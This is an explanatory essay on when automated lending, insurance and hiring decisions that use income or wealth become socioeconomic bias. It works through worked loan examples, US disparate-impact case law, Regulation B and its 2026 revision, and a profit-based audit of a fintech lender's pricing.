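# When using income or wealth information in automated decisions counts as socioeconomic bias

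## Why a response to income can be justified or biased, and how the law tells the two apart

Automated decisions show socioeconomic bias when they treat poorer people worse in ways that the purpose of the decision does not justify. Lenders, insurers, landlords and employers use software to score applicants, and much of it uses financial information such as income, debts, savings and past payments. Using this information is often appropriate. A lender needs to know whether a borrower will repay, and income is relevant to that, so a score is not biased just because it changes with income.

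Whether a response to income is justified or biased depends on the target, meaning the outcome that the decision-maker may legitimately try to predict, and on how much a given fact reveals about that target. The target is repayment for a lender, rent payment for a landlord, insured losses for an insurer and job performance for an employer. A lender cannot observe future repayment when someone applies, so it uses proxies, which are observable inputs that stand in for repayment. Some proxies measure ability to pay fairly directly. Others, called class markers, only signal social class, such as an occupation, a neighbourhood, a school or the receipt of benefits.

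### One loan, three changes

Take a loan with a payment of 900 a month, and change one thing about the application at a time.

| Change to the application | Payment as a share of income | Income left after the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income falls from 4,000 to 2,000 | 22.5%, then 45% | 3,100, then 1,100 |
| Income falls from 20,000 to 10,000 | 4.5%, then 9% | 19,100, then 9,100 |
| Income stays at 4,000, the address becomes a trailer park | 22.5% throughout | 3,100 throughout |

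An auditor can test a scoring system this way by changing one input, holding the others fixed, and recording how far the score moves. The size of the change is how much the system relies on that input. If the score drops in every row, an auditor who checks only whether it moved will flag every row, mixing a sensible response with a probable injustice.

The borrower whose pay fell to 2,000 would hand over nearly half of it and live on 1,100. However the lender models repayment, that makes repayment less likely. A score that did not change would leave out what the lender most needs to know, and the borrower would also suffer if the loan went bad. The score could still fall too far, but some fall is a warranted use of the fact, meaning reliance in proportion to what the fact shows about the target.

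The cut from 20,000 to 10,000 also halves the borrower's income, but the payment then takes only 9% of it, a smaller share than it took from the person on 4,000 before any cut. A small fall in the score is defensible, since a sudden halving of pay may mean a lost job or a failing business. A fall as steep as the one for the borrower on 2,000 would not be defensible, because the system would then be reacting to income itself rather than the burden of the loan. A score built that way will also mark down low earners who ask for small loans, even if it may look harmless for someone on 10,000 a month, who is not poor. Someone on 2,000 who wants a loan with a payment of 180 would pay 9% too. But share of income is only a proxy for repayment, and she has less left over (1,820 against 9,100), so the lender can fairly treat the two somewhat differently.

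The trailer park address does not change the burden. It may still correlate with default across the whole population. But if borrowers with the same income, debts and payment record repay equally well wherever they live, the address adds no predictive information, and the drop is a class penalty, meaning worse treatment of poorer people beyond what a legitimate target supports. The case is harder to judge if some difference in repayment remains after those comparisons, and harder still if the lender takes the home as security, because the kind of home then affects what the lender could recover.

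### Three baselines

Calling a decision biased means comparing it with some treatment taken as correct, the normative baseline. *Algorithmic Unfairness Through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) credits the legal theorist Westen with the point that choosing a comparator, the person against whom a court measures the complainant's treatment, also fixes the baseline. If the borrower on 2,000 is compared with herself at her old salary, the rule is to ignore finances. If she is compared with another borrower whose payment would take 45% of income, the rule is to follow task relevance. If she is compared with herself as she would have been without the disadvantages that left her with little money, the rule is to compensate for disadvantage.

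Ignoring finances is the easiest rule to state and enforce, and in some settings it is plainly right. A patient's bank balance, for example, has no bearing on a diagnosis. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a Harvard Law Review chapter, surveys seventy-five state and federal bills from January 2022 to September 2024 and describes a group of proposals that restrict what information goes into an AI system. These proposals typically bar protected characteristics such as race, or proxies for them such as income, education or zip code. A California law limits AI systems in health care to medical histories and clinical information.

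In lending, the same rule would allow the loan that takes 45% of income. It may also fail to achieve its own aim. The chapter cites the economists Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie, who argue that race correlates so strongly with other facts that hiding it from a sentencing algorithm will not prevent disparities and could make them worse. Income plausibly behaves the same way. A credit model without income data can partly infer income from address, schooling and occupation, so the ban would replace reliance on salary with reliance on proxies such as living in a trailer park.

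Task relevance lets a decision respond to a financial fact only as far as the fact bears on the target. This explains why the rows of the table differ, and it fits how people judge fairness. *Fair Enough?* (2023) reports research in which relevance was by far the most important reason people gave for seeing an input as fair, and gains in accuracy joined it once the researchers offered that option. The same work also notes that if every variable that correlates with the outcome is legitimate, hardly anything counts as indirect discrimination, because almost everything correlates with almost everything. A defender of task relevance therefore has to require that the response be proportionate to the fact's relevance, which is much harder to check than correlation.

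The legal scholar Deborah Hellman raises a deeper objection, which is that a prediction can be accurate because of a past wrong. As *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) summarises her account, a decision compounds injustice when it takes a wrong that someone has suffered, or the effects of that wrong, as a reason to leave the person worse off still. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) points out that her account applies even when the decision-maker had no part in the original wrong. The usual example is an American health-care algorithm that chose patients for extra care by their past health costs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated black patients' needs.

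That example is an easy one because the algorithm measured its target badly, using cost instead of illness, so even a strict believer in task relevance would condemn it. *Compounding Injustice* (2020) gives a purer case from criminal justice. Imagine records in which black offenders always reoffend and other offenders never do. A perfect predictor passes calibration, the test that predicted rates match observed rates within each group, and the companion tests of balance between groups. The paper argues that something is still wrong with it. But the example assumes that biased policing shaped the records, so it also involves bad measurement.

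Lending is a clearer example. Suppose lenders once shut a family out of home ownership because of its race, and the daughter now has no savings. She is more likely to miss a payment if she loses her job. The lender's data correctly reflect that risk, so it charges her more, and the higher price makes it harder for her to save. The price meets the standard of task relevance, but Hellman objects to it.

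*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) objects that Hellman's account condemns too much. It compares a predictive policing algorithm trained on tainted crime data with an algorithm that processes video, and argues that her reasoning condemns both, because unjust social conditions lie behind the racial differences in crime that either one picks up. The same problem arises in lending. Injustice lies behind nearly every fact about a poor person's finances, so a strict ban on compounding would forbid the lender to react even when the payment rises to 45% of income. Such a ban would have the same main defect as the rule of ignoring finances. A weaker version of her account is still defensible. Compounding would count against a decision, but the lender or the legislature would have to weigh it against other reasons, including the borrower's interest in avoiding a loan she cannot repay.

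The compensation view goes further, holding that decision-makers should offset disadvantage. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* cites the legal scholars Collins and Khaitan for the view that rules against indirect discrimination serve substantive equality, meaning valuable opportunities for everybody, even where dominant groups lose out in the short term. Anyone who takes this view has to say which disadvantages count. *Algorithmic Pluralism* contrasts Hellman's argument, which requires an original wrong, with the position of another theorist, Eidelson, that a severe enough pattern of unequal opportunity is sufficient. The difference matters greatly for poverty, because a person can be poor through illness or bad luck without anyone having wronged her, and only Eidelson's version clearly covers her.

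The objection in principle, made in the April 2025 presidential order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), is that the law promises equal opportunity rather than equal outcomes and treats people as individuals rather than as members of a group. The practical objection seems stronger here. Approving the 45% loan out of sympathy may lead to a default. A subsidised rate would help the borrower, but the lender's other customers or its owners would then pay to remedy a harm that is arguably the responsibility of the public or of whoever caused it.

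### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American discrimination law is closest to task relevance, with some elements of compensation. Its statutes forbid discrimination based on listed characteristics, called protected grounds. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment and lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin; other statutes give similar protection in housing, credit and federally funded programmes. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected ground, as when a lender refuses a woman because she is a woman. Disparate impact requires no proof of a bad motive and concerns a rule that is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on a protected group and lacks sufficient justification.

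The Supreme Court set out the second idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had confined black workers at a North Carolina power plant to the lowest-paid department. When it ended that policy in 1965, it began requiring a high school diploma to transfer out of the department, and it soon let workers qualify by passing general aptitude tests instead. In the state at that time, 34% of white men and 12% of black men had finished high school. White employees hired before the diploma rule were doing the better jobs satisfactorily without one. The Court struck down the requirements, writing that "The touchstone is business necessity." *Griggs* is also relevant to poverty because a diploma is a marker of class as well as a proxy for race.

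Chief Justice Burger's opinion allows an employer to select on ability but requires it to show that it is doing so. He wrote that Congress did not command employers to prefer the less qualified because of minority origins, and that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". That passage governs the result, although an earlier one sounds like a requirement to compensate for disadvantage. There he borrows the fable in which someone offers milk to a stork and a fox in a vessel that only one of them can use, and writes that Congress had required a vessel that all job-seekers can use.

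From *Griggs* and a 1975 case, *Albemarle Paper v. Moody*, courts built a procedure that passes the burden of proof back and forth.

1. Disparity. The person who sues shows that the rule selects people in a significantly unequal pattern across a protected ground.
2. Business necessity. The employer must then show that the rule is related to the job and consistent with the needs of the business.
3. Less discriminatory alternative. If the employer succeeds, the person who sues can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same aim with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refused to adopt it.

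A disparity therefore opens the inquiry without deciding it, and a good business reason can lose to a better method.

### A height and weight rule for prison guards

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) illustrates every step. Dianne Rawlinson was 22 and had a college degree in correctional psychology when she applied to be a prison guard in Alabama. State law required guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, an account by the group that brought her case, gives her height as 5 feet 2 inches and her weight as 110 pounds. The state turned her down, and she sued under Title VII on behalf of women in her position.

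For the disparity she relied on national figures. The height rule would exclude 33.29% of American women aged 18 to 79 and 1.28% of men; the weight rule, 22.29% of women and 2.35% of men. Together, the trial court found, they would exclude 41.13% of women and less than 1% of men. (The last number cannot be right, as the Court noticed in a footnote, since the weight rule alone excludes more men than that. No party had challenged it, and against 41% the slip did not matter.)

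Alabama replied that Rawlinson should have counted actual applicants. The Court disagreed, because people who know that they fall short of a published rule do not apply, so the pool of applicants already reflects the rule. Dissenting in *Dothard*, Justice White doubted that many of the women seriously interested in guarding prisons would fail the minimums, and he faulted Rawlinson for offering no evidence about them. The same dispute arises over income rules. A landlord who advertises a minimum income will receive few applications from people below it, so a study of rejected applicants will miss most of the people the rule keeps out.

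Alabama defended its height and weight minimums by arguing that height and weight are related to strength, and that a guard needs strength. It never said how much strength the job required, and it offered no evidence of any kind for the particular numbers. The statute allowed waivers for good cause, but the Court gave that provision no weight because the state had not told applicants about waivers and the prison board had never requested one. The Court ruled for Rawlinson on the height and weight rule, noting briefly that if strength is what matters, the state can devise and validate a test that measures it directly.

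Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Accountability*, draw two questions from this, and the rest of the subject depends heavily on them. The first is whether the target is legitimate, so that it can justify a difference in outcomes between groups. The second is whether the proxy is tied closely enough to the target, or systematically penalises members of a protected group who meet the target. For example, a strong woman who weighs 110 pounds meets a strength target but fails a minimum weight used as a proxy for it.

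This reading goes somewhat further than the case. Alabama had offered no evidence, so the Court never had to decide how close the connection must be. Justice Rehnquist, joined by two colleagues, stressed this in a separate opinion. He wrote that with better evidence, a court might find that height and weight predict strength accurately enough. He added that Alabama could have named a different target, the appearance of strength, since tall and heavy guards may have a psychological effect on prisoners. That suggestion shows why the legitimacy of the target needs its own scrutiny, because a defendant who can redescribe the target until it nearly matches the proxy can always make the proxy look excellent.

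Predictive accuracy alone does not settle the second question either. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of redlining, which means refusing loans across a whole neighbourhood with many minority residents on the assumption that its average credit risk is high. Creditworthiness is a legitimate target, and the neighbourhood may well correlate with it, but courts have held that the correlation does not justify the practice because it penalises residents who have good credit. The trailer-park address is the same kind of input. A lender that already has the applicant's income and payment record has a more direct way to assess creditworthiness, just as the prison could test applicants for strength. In the example of the fall in pay to 2,000, the proxy is far closer to the target, though an alternative may exist there too. A record of having paid a similar monthly sum on the same income is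 better evidence about her than the ratio is.

Bartlett and colleagues turn the second question into a statistical procedure, the input accountability test. It is uncertain whether courts would demand anything so strict. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* reports a worry among scholars that employers will defend an algorithm merely by showing that they designed it to optimise for a business need. *Algorithmic Unfairness Through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* raises a similar concern about European courts, which may accept accuracy on a test set as a justification. A rejected applicant can rarely see how the company gathered its data, and accuracy on that data proves little if the recorded outcomes are themselves skewed.

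Rawlinson lost the other part of her case in *Dothard*. While the suit was pending, Alabama adopted a regulation that kept women out of "contact" posts, those in close physical proximity to inmates, in its maximum-security prisons for men, which closed about three quarters of the guard jobs to them. This was open and deliberate disparate treatment, which Title VII permits only where sex is a genuine occupational qualification. The Court called that exception extremely narrow but upheld the regulation. It reasoned that the prisons were so violent and understaffed, with sex offenders scattered through open dormitories, that a woman's presence could itself endanger security. Justice Marshall objected that a federal court had already found those conditions unconstitutional, and that the reasoning sounded like two wrongs making a right. His objection that the state was using its own wrong as a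 reason to turn women away closely resembles Hellman's.

### Poverty is not a protected ground

Rawlinson could sue because the statute lists sex as a protected trait. US federal law generally does not protect poverty itself. The leading constitutional case is *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973). Texas paid for its schools partly from local property taxes. Edgewood, the poorest district in the San Antonio area, had $5,960 of taxable property per pupil, while Alamo Heights, the richest, had more than $49,000. Edgewood taxed itself at a higher rate but still spent $356 per pupil, including federal money, compared with $594 in Alamo Heights. A lower court held that wealth was a suspect classification, which requires a state to show a compelling reason for its law.

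The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It found at least three possible meanings of "the poor": people below some poverty line, people poorer than others, and people of any income who live in poor districts. It called the last group "large, diverse, and amorphous". Earlier plaintiffs who had won on grounds of poverty, such as criminal defendants who could not pay for a trial transcript and political candidates who could not pay a filing fee, had been wholly unable to pay and had wholly lost some benefit as a result. The Court observed that wealth discrimination alone had never been enough to trigger its strictest review. Kenneth Karst, in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez*, takes the decision to mean that "the Court wanted the subject to go away."

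*Rodriguez* binds governments, whereas private lenders and employers are subject to statutes. Title VII does not list poverty as a protected ground, though some other laws protect poorer people in certain settings. Disparate impact therefore applies to an income rule only indirectly, through the rule's effect on race, sex or another listed ground. A borrower whom the lender marks down for living in the trailer park may have a claim if its residents are disproportionately members of a protected group. Otherwise, she has no federal disparate-impact claim on that basis, however arbitrary the lender was.

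Even the indirect route, disparate-impact liability, has narrowed. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, makes it federal policy to eliminate this liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Federal Register text requires agencies, consistent with applicable law, to give enforcement low priority, review pending cases and reconsider existing court settlements. The order describes a near-insurmountable presumption of guilt wherever outcomes differ, but an employer can win by showing that its rule relates to the job. *Trump’s Executive Order*, from the civil-rights coalition The Leadership Conference, argues that the order misunderstands the law. An order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.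 Private plaintiffs can therefore still sue under that act. They cannot sue for disparate impact under Title VI, which governs federally funded programmes. The Leadership Conference's *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources* cites a 2001 ruling that leaves enforcement of the disparate-impact regulations to the federal government, and the Justice Department rescinded portions of its own regulations in December 2025. A 2026 rule on credit and a proposed rule on housing continue the retreat from disparate impact. These changes affect the doctrine's legal force, but an auditor can still ask whether a target is legitimate and whether a proxy fits it.

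Applying the reasoning in *Dothard* to class, with poorer people in the place of women, is an argument by analogy. Much of that reasoning still applies. The decision-maker still has to name a target, produce evidence for the proxy, and explain why a more direct measure would not do. The person to consider is now someone with little money who was refused a loan but would have repaid it.

The disparity step, however, cannot distinguish a justified income rule from a biased one. A minimum income of 3,000 excludes everyone below that figure and no one above it. The disparity is total whether the rule is careful or careless, so the outcome depends on the justification and the alternatives. This happens because income is part of what the lender is trying to assess, whereas sex is not part of strength. The group is also harder to define, as the Court found in *Rodriguez*. Sex was already an established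 category, while an auditor of class has to choose a cut-off or a scale, and the choice can change the result.

The moral case for the analogy is also weaker. The Court in *Rodriguez* denied that residents of poor districts had suffered the history of purposeful unequal treatment, or the political powerlessness, that calls for special protection. One can dispute whether the same is true of poor people in general. But part of the reason for making Duke Power justify its diploma rule was that the company had openly discriminated by race until 1965. Someone who wants to make lenders justify an income rule to the poor will need a different argument.

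## Lending: minimum incomes and the creditworthiness test

A bank might require a minimum income for overdraft credit, which lets customers spend past zero up to an agreed limit. American regulators used this example for decades to explain when a neutral lending rule is lawful. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending, and the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003) implements it. In comment 6(a)-2 of the regulation's official commentary, the Board observed that an income requirement could lead a bank to reject women and minority applicants more often than men and nonminority applicants. The requirement would probably still be lawful if it had a "demonstrable relationship" to creditworthiness "for the level of credit involved".

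Regulation B exists in two versions. The Board wrote the original, and in 2011 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over responsibility for most lenders and reissued the text almost unchanged. The CFPB deleted the comment from its version in 2026 because it no longer accepts that ECOA covers disparate impact. The Board's version, which still applies to certain car dealers, contained the comment as of July 17, 2026.

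### One minimum income, two credit lines

The Board's example depends mainly on the phrase about the level of credit. Suppose a bank requires a monthly income of 3,000 for every overdraft line it offers, and its past records show that the following shares of customers failed to repay (the figures are invented).

| Monthly income | Default on a 500 line | Default on a 5,000 line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 5% | 19% |
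| 2,000 to 3,000 | 4% | 11% |
| 3,000 to 4,000 | 4% | 6% |
| Above 4,000 | 4% | 4% |

A woman with an income of 2,500 who challenges the rule would first show that the bank turns away significantly more women than men. The bank would then have to justify the rule. It has a good case for the 5,000 credit line, because customers just below the cut-off default almost twice as often as customers just above it, but almost none for the 500 line, because people on 2,500 repay as reliably as people on 6,000. The bank has to show that this minimum is related to repayment of this amount, so proving that income predicts default across all its lending would not help.

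Even on the 5,000 line, the bank could lose at the last step if a less disparate method would serve its purpose as well. The bank might offer the woman on 2,500 a line of 1,000, or look at her account, which already shows what comes in each month and how she has handled past overdrafts. If that record predicts repayment at least as well as the cut-off does, and excludes fewer women, the cut-off is hard to defend. But the alternative has to work as well as the cut-off, so the bank does not have to adopt a method that admits more women and also leads to more defaults. The comment therefore fits the task-relevance baseline rather than the compensation one.

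The Board notes elsewhere in the commentary that a creditor does not have to consider income, so a bank that ignores salaries and relies on payment history also complies.

### Income from public assistance

ECOA directly protects one financial fact. Since 1976, it has forbidden lenders to discriminate against an applicant because all or part of her income comes from a public assistance programme. Lenders may still consider the amount of that income and its "probable continuance", Regulation B's term for how long it is likely to last.

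If two applicants each receive 2,000 a month, one from temporary warehouse work and the other from a disability benefit, the lender may refuse both because 2,000 is too little for the loan. It is not allowed to count the benefit as only 1,600. It may ask how long the benefit will continue, and the Federal Reserve Board gives the example of benefits that depend on the status of the applicant's dependants. A mother whose payments stop when her son turns eighteen next spring has less secure income over a four-year loan than this month's payment suggests. The lender can take that into account, as it can with a fixed-term contract that is about to end.

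The Board requires the lender to judge benefit income, along with part-time wages, pensions and child support, by the applicant's actual circumstances and not by aggregate statistics. Even if a lender's records showed that people on benefits default more often than wage earners with the same income, it could not mark down the woman on the disability benefit for that reason. The limit is tighter for automated scoring than for a loan officer. The officer may consider that an applicant receives benefits in order to work out something relevant to creditworthiness, such as when the payments end. A statistical scoring system may not use receipt of benefits as a variable, even if it would improve the predictions, because age is the only protected characteristic such a system may use.

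This goes beyond task relevance, since it can require a lender to give up accuracy. One defence is that receiving benefits is a class marker, and that anything it predicts beyond the size and duration of the income probably reflects something else, such as a lack of savings, which the lender could ask about. A lender might answer that asking is expensive and applicants' replies are unreliable. That is sometimes true, and the law then makes the lender or its other customers pay for the lost accuracy.

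A lender may accept an applicant's total stated income, or it may check the reliability of each part. If it checks only some parts, it must treat any protected income it has not checked as reliable. Suppose a system verifies wages through a payroll service but enters benefits as zero because it has no similar connection to the benefits office. Even if nobody intended to penalise people on benefits, the system has excluded protected income without checking it, which the Board's commentary forbids.

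However, the Board also lets a lender consider whether it could garnish the income, which means taking part of it by court order after a default. By law, ordinary creditors cannot garnish many benefits. A lender that counts this against the woman on the disability benefit is responding to a real difference in what it could recover, which is relevant to the task. But that difference comes from the source of her income, so she can end up worse off than the warehouse worker for a reason very close to the one the act prohibits.

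### Creditworthiness and willingness to pay

The minimum-income example assumes that creditworthiness is the right target, but a lender might prefer to target profit, which depends only partly on repayment. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, report that creditworthiness is the only business objective that American courts have recognised as sufficient to justify disparities in lending. They cite *A.B. & S. Auto Service v. South Shore Bank* (1997), in which a federal trial court in Illinois required a lender's practice to have a "manifest relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), a trial court in Massachusetts rejected the argument that competitive "market forces" justified differences in loan terms between African American and white borrowers, noting that earlier courts had turned it down because it would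 let lenders set prices on "subjective criteria beyond creditworthiness".

Suppose two women each borrow 1,000 for a year, and each has a 5% chance of paying nothing back. The first has offers from several banks, so the lender charges her 13.7% interest. The second needs the money to repair the car she drives to work, and no other lender operates where she lives. She will accept 20%, and the lender's software charges her that rate because it has learned that people in her area usually accept it.

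The software charges the second woman more because it predicts that she lacks alternatives and will accept the higher price. That prediction may be entirely accurate, and the higher price makes money, but her risk is the same as the first woman's. If profit were an acceptable target, a lender could justify any profitable disparity. Justice Rehnquist's idea of renaming the target in *Dothard* carried the same danger. Fixing the target at creditworthiness prevents this. Charging poorer borrowers more because they have fewer options then fails the test, however profitable it is, and closely fits the definition of a class penalty. To sue, though, the second woman would still have to connect the price to a protected ground.

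Sellers of most things charge what buyers will pay, and a lender might argue that only the wider margin makes her area worth serving. If she would otherwise get no loan, a loan at 20% may be better for her. The argument is strongest where serving the area costs more, but then the lender is justifying the rate by its costs rather than by her willingness to pay.

Costs are a harder case than the court rulings suggest. If processing any loan costs 50, that is 10% of a loan of 500 but 1% of a loan of 5,000. Poorer people tend to borrow smaller sums, so they would pay higher rates even if everyone's risk were identical. A strict rule that lenders may consider only creditworthiness would prohibit this. Regulation B is more permissive, because it requires a scoring system to serve the lender's legitimate business interests, which include limiting operating expenses as well as bad debts. A price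 that passes on the real cost of making a small loan seems defensible as a warranted response, but income should then play no part in it, so a rich person who borrows 500 should pay the same 50.

The rulings against market forces also predate machine-learning pricing. Coots and colleagues note that nobody has yet litigated the issue for algorithmic pricing, but they expect the same principles to apply.

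### Testing prices by their profit

An outsider cannot easily tell whether a lender based a price on risk or on the borrower's willingness to pay. Comparing interest rates between groups is not enough, because one group may be riskier. Comparing rates among applicants with similar finances requires knowing every fact the lender used, and lending models may use thousands. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing profits instead. If a lender sets each price to match the borrower's risk, loans to every group should earn about the same return after defaults.

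The loans of 1,000 for one year show how this works.

| Actual chance of default | Interest rate | Average repaid per 1,000 lent | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.7% | 1,080 | 8% |
| 10% | 20% | 1,080 | 8% |
| 5% | 20% | 1,140 | 14% |

Borrowers with a 10% risk pay much more than borrowers with a 5% risk, but the lender earns 8% from both, so the difference in price covers only the difference in losses. The woman with no other lender nearby belongs in the last row, because the lender makes 14% on people like her. The extra 6 points roughly measure the overcharge.

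Coots and colleagues applied this test to a large American fintech platform (an online lender that approves and prices loans entirely by software). They had records of 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, including every monthly repayment. For each group they pooled the payments and calculated the internal rate of return. If L is the amount lent and R1, R2 and so on are the monthly repayments, the internal rate of return is the monthly rate m that solves L = R1/(1+m) + R2/(1+m)² + …, converted to a yearly figure. Lenders are not allowed to ask personal-loan applicants for their race, so the platform estimated race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names.

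Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, compared with 7.7% for loans to Black borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. By this test, the platform was charging Black borrowers and men too little for their risk, and women too much.

Higher profit on one group need not mean unfair pricing if that group is riskier and the lender wants a higher return for taking risks, but this does not explain the gaps in this platform's profits. Although the platform set higher target returns for loans on which it expected larger losses, its targets were among the highest for Black borrowers and men, the groups on which it earned least. Risk aversion would therefore have produced the opposite gaps. The researchers also considered whether the gaps arose because Black borrowers and men were better at turning down expensive offers. They used separate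 data on loan applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what the returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the first loan requested, and the gaps remained.

The more likely explanation is poor calibration. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same inputs, without race or sex. The substitute predicted default accurately for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it clearly underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. The platform's actual prices fit this explanation. Among borrowers charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

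Adding estimated race and sex to the substitute model fixed the calibration but hardly changed its overall accuracy. The usual measure of accuracy, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, rose from 0.665 to 0.667. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the calibration problem. With the corrected model, approvals would fall by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and rise by 1.5 points for women, and the average interest rate for Black borrowers would rise by 0.8 points. The law calls for prices that match each group's risk, but lenders could not lawfully use this model, the most direct way to set such prices, because using race or sex to set a price is disparate treatment.

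The audit covers a single lender and tests only prices. If a lender refused good applicants at random from one group and priced the rest fairly, the profits would look normal. The audit tests for bias by race and sex but has no results by income or class, so it does not show whether the platform overcharged poor people.

The same test could be run on income, and one part would be easier because lenders record income and would not have to guess it from a name. Two corrections would matter more than they did for race and sex. Poorer borrowers are often riskier, so a lender that charges for risk will earn more on them even if it charges nothing extra for their lack of options. They also take smaller loans, and a return calculated from repayments alone ignores the 50 that each loan costs to process. A gap that remained after both corrections would be good evidence of a class penalty.

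Miscalibration is also less likely to follow income than race. The substitute model was miscalibrated for groups that were not among its inputs, whereas a lender's model usually includes income and can learn how default varies with it. Family wealth is different. Coots and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation among many, that borrowers with the same recorded finances may differ in how much informal support they can get in a crisis. Suppose two people earn 2,000 a month and have identical credit records, but only one has parents who could lend her 500. A model without data on the parents will give both the same price, which is slightly too low for the person without help. Perfect accuracy would require asking about the parents and charging that person more. Anyone who thinks fairness depends only on task relevance has to accept that result, which is probably the least attractive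 thing about the view. Hellman's objection to compounding injustice would apply if that person's parents have no money because of a past wrong.

### Thin credit files

A loan's price can also be right on average for a group but wrong for most of its members. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that widely used American credit scores predict default less precisely for low-income and minority borrowers. They attributed this mainly to limited data, since these borrowers often have few past loans on record, and much less to how the scoring models were built.

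Imprecise risk estimates hurt safe borrowers who have little credit history. Suppose 100 borrowers have long credit histories, and 80 of them have a 5% risk of default while 20 have a 30% risk. The average risk is 10%, but the lender can tell the two types apart from their files, so the 80 safe borrowers pay 13.7% interest. Another 100 borrowers are poorer and have the same mix of risks, but their files are almost empty. The lender can't tell them apart, so it treats each one as a 10% risk and charges them all 20%. If the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 8%, it lends to 80 people in the first group and nobody in the second.

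Both sets of predictions are calibrated, because 10% of the second group will default. The profit test shows no bias either, since the lender earns 8% on each group. But comparing group averages hides two effects. Eighty reliable people pay 6.3 points more than equally reliable people with fuller files, or get no loan. The 20 risky borrowers in the second group gain if the lender approves them, because they pay far less than their risk would justify.

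This is not obviously bias, since the lender knows very little about the applicant and has relied on each fact in proportion to what it shows. It matters more whether the lender could have found out more at reasonable cost, which is the question about alternatives from the last step of the legal test. Regulation B helps the applicant somewhat by requiring the lender to consider any information she presents suggesting that her credit history misrepresents her. At her request, the lender must also consider her record of repaying a creditor that does not report to the credit bureaus, if it would have counted the same kind of record from a bureau. But she has to raise this information herself, and few people who apply through an app will know that they can.

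Collecting more data about everyone would reduce the noise but add more class markers. In the United States, Regulation B lets a lender consider almost any information it has obtained, as long as it does not use the information to discriminate on a protected ground. The European Union's new consumer credit law, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which applies from November 20, 2026, restricts what lenders can consider when assessing creditworthiness. They must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate to the nature, duration, value and risks of the credit. They cannot use sensitive categories of personal data, such as health and ethnic origin, or information from social networks.

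The directive's requirement that data be proportionate to the value of the credit resembles the Board's phrase about the level of credit involved, although it governs what data lenders gather rather than whether a cut-off is fair. A European lender would struggle to justify examining a year of grocery purchases for an overdraft of 500. The limit protects applicants from lenders who would look for signs of class in their shopping. It could also leave a reliable borrower with little credit history unable to show that she is reliable, unless the lender can use plainly financial data, such as her regular bills. The directive also forbids credit conditions that discriminate on the grounds listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include property and social origin, but it allows differences justified by objective criteria. On paper, this ban comes closer to protecting poorer people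 as such than anything in ECOA.

### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22, 2026 and effective from July 21, removed disparate impact, which regulators call the "effects test" in this setting, from the Bureau's version of the regulation. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. Under the new text, ECOA does not provide for the effects test. A neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if it functions as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it with the intention of helping or harming people on that ground. The Bureau also removed the minimum-income example and its requirement that the lender relate its cut-off to creditworthiness.

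The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA lacks the kind of wording the Supreme Court has pointed to when finding disparate impact in other statutes. Those statutes contain phrases about the consequences of an action. Employment law forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids a seller or landlord to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" the listed grounds. When the Federal Reserve Board adopted the effects test in 1977, it relied on congressional committee reports, including a 1976 Senate report that named *Griggs* as a guide to applying the act. The CFPB holds that a committee report cannot supply what the statute leaves out. It adds that fear of liability may push lenders into adjusting their policies by race, which would raise constitutional problems.

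By contrast, the National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) treats "on the basis of" as a signal that disparate-impact claims are available. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court had used that phrase in *Griggs* shortly before Congress passed ECOA. This point seems fairly weak because, as the Bureau replies, the Court in *Griggs* used "because of" in much the same way.

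A better objection comes from the Fair Housing Act, which has a section that forbids discrimination in home lending and, like ECOA, does not mention consequences. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this section covers disparate impact anyway. The Bureau answers that the adjacent exemption for property appraisers would be pointless if only intentional discrimination counted, and that ECOA has no such exemption. This difference is real, but it is weak evidence that Congress meant one test for mortgages and another for car loans.

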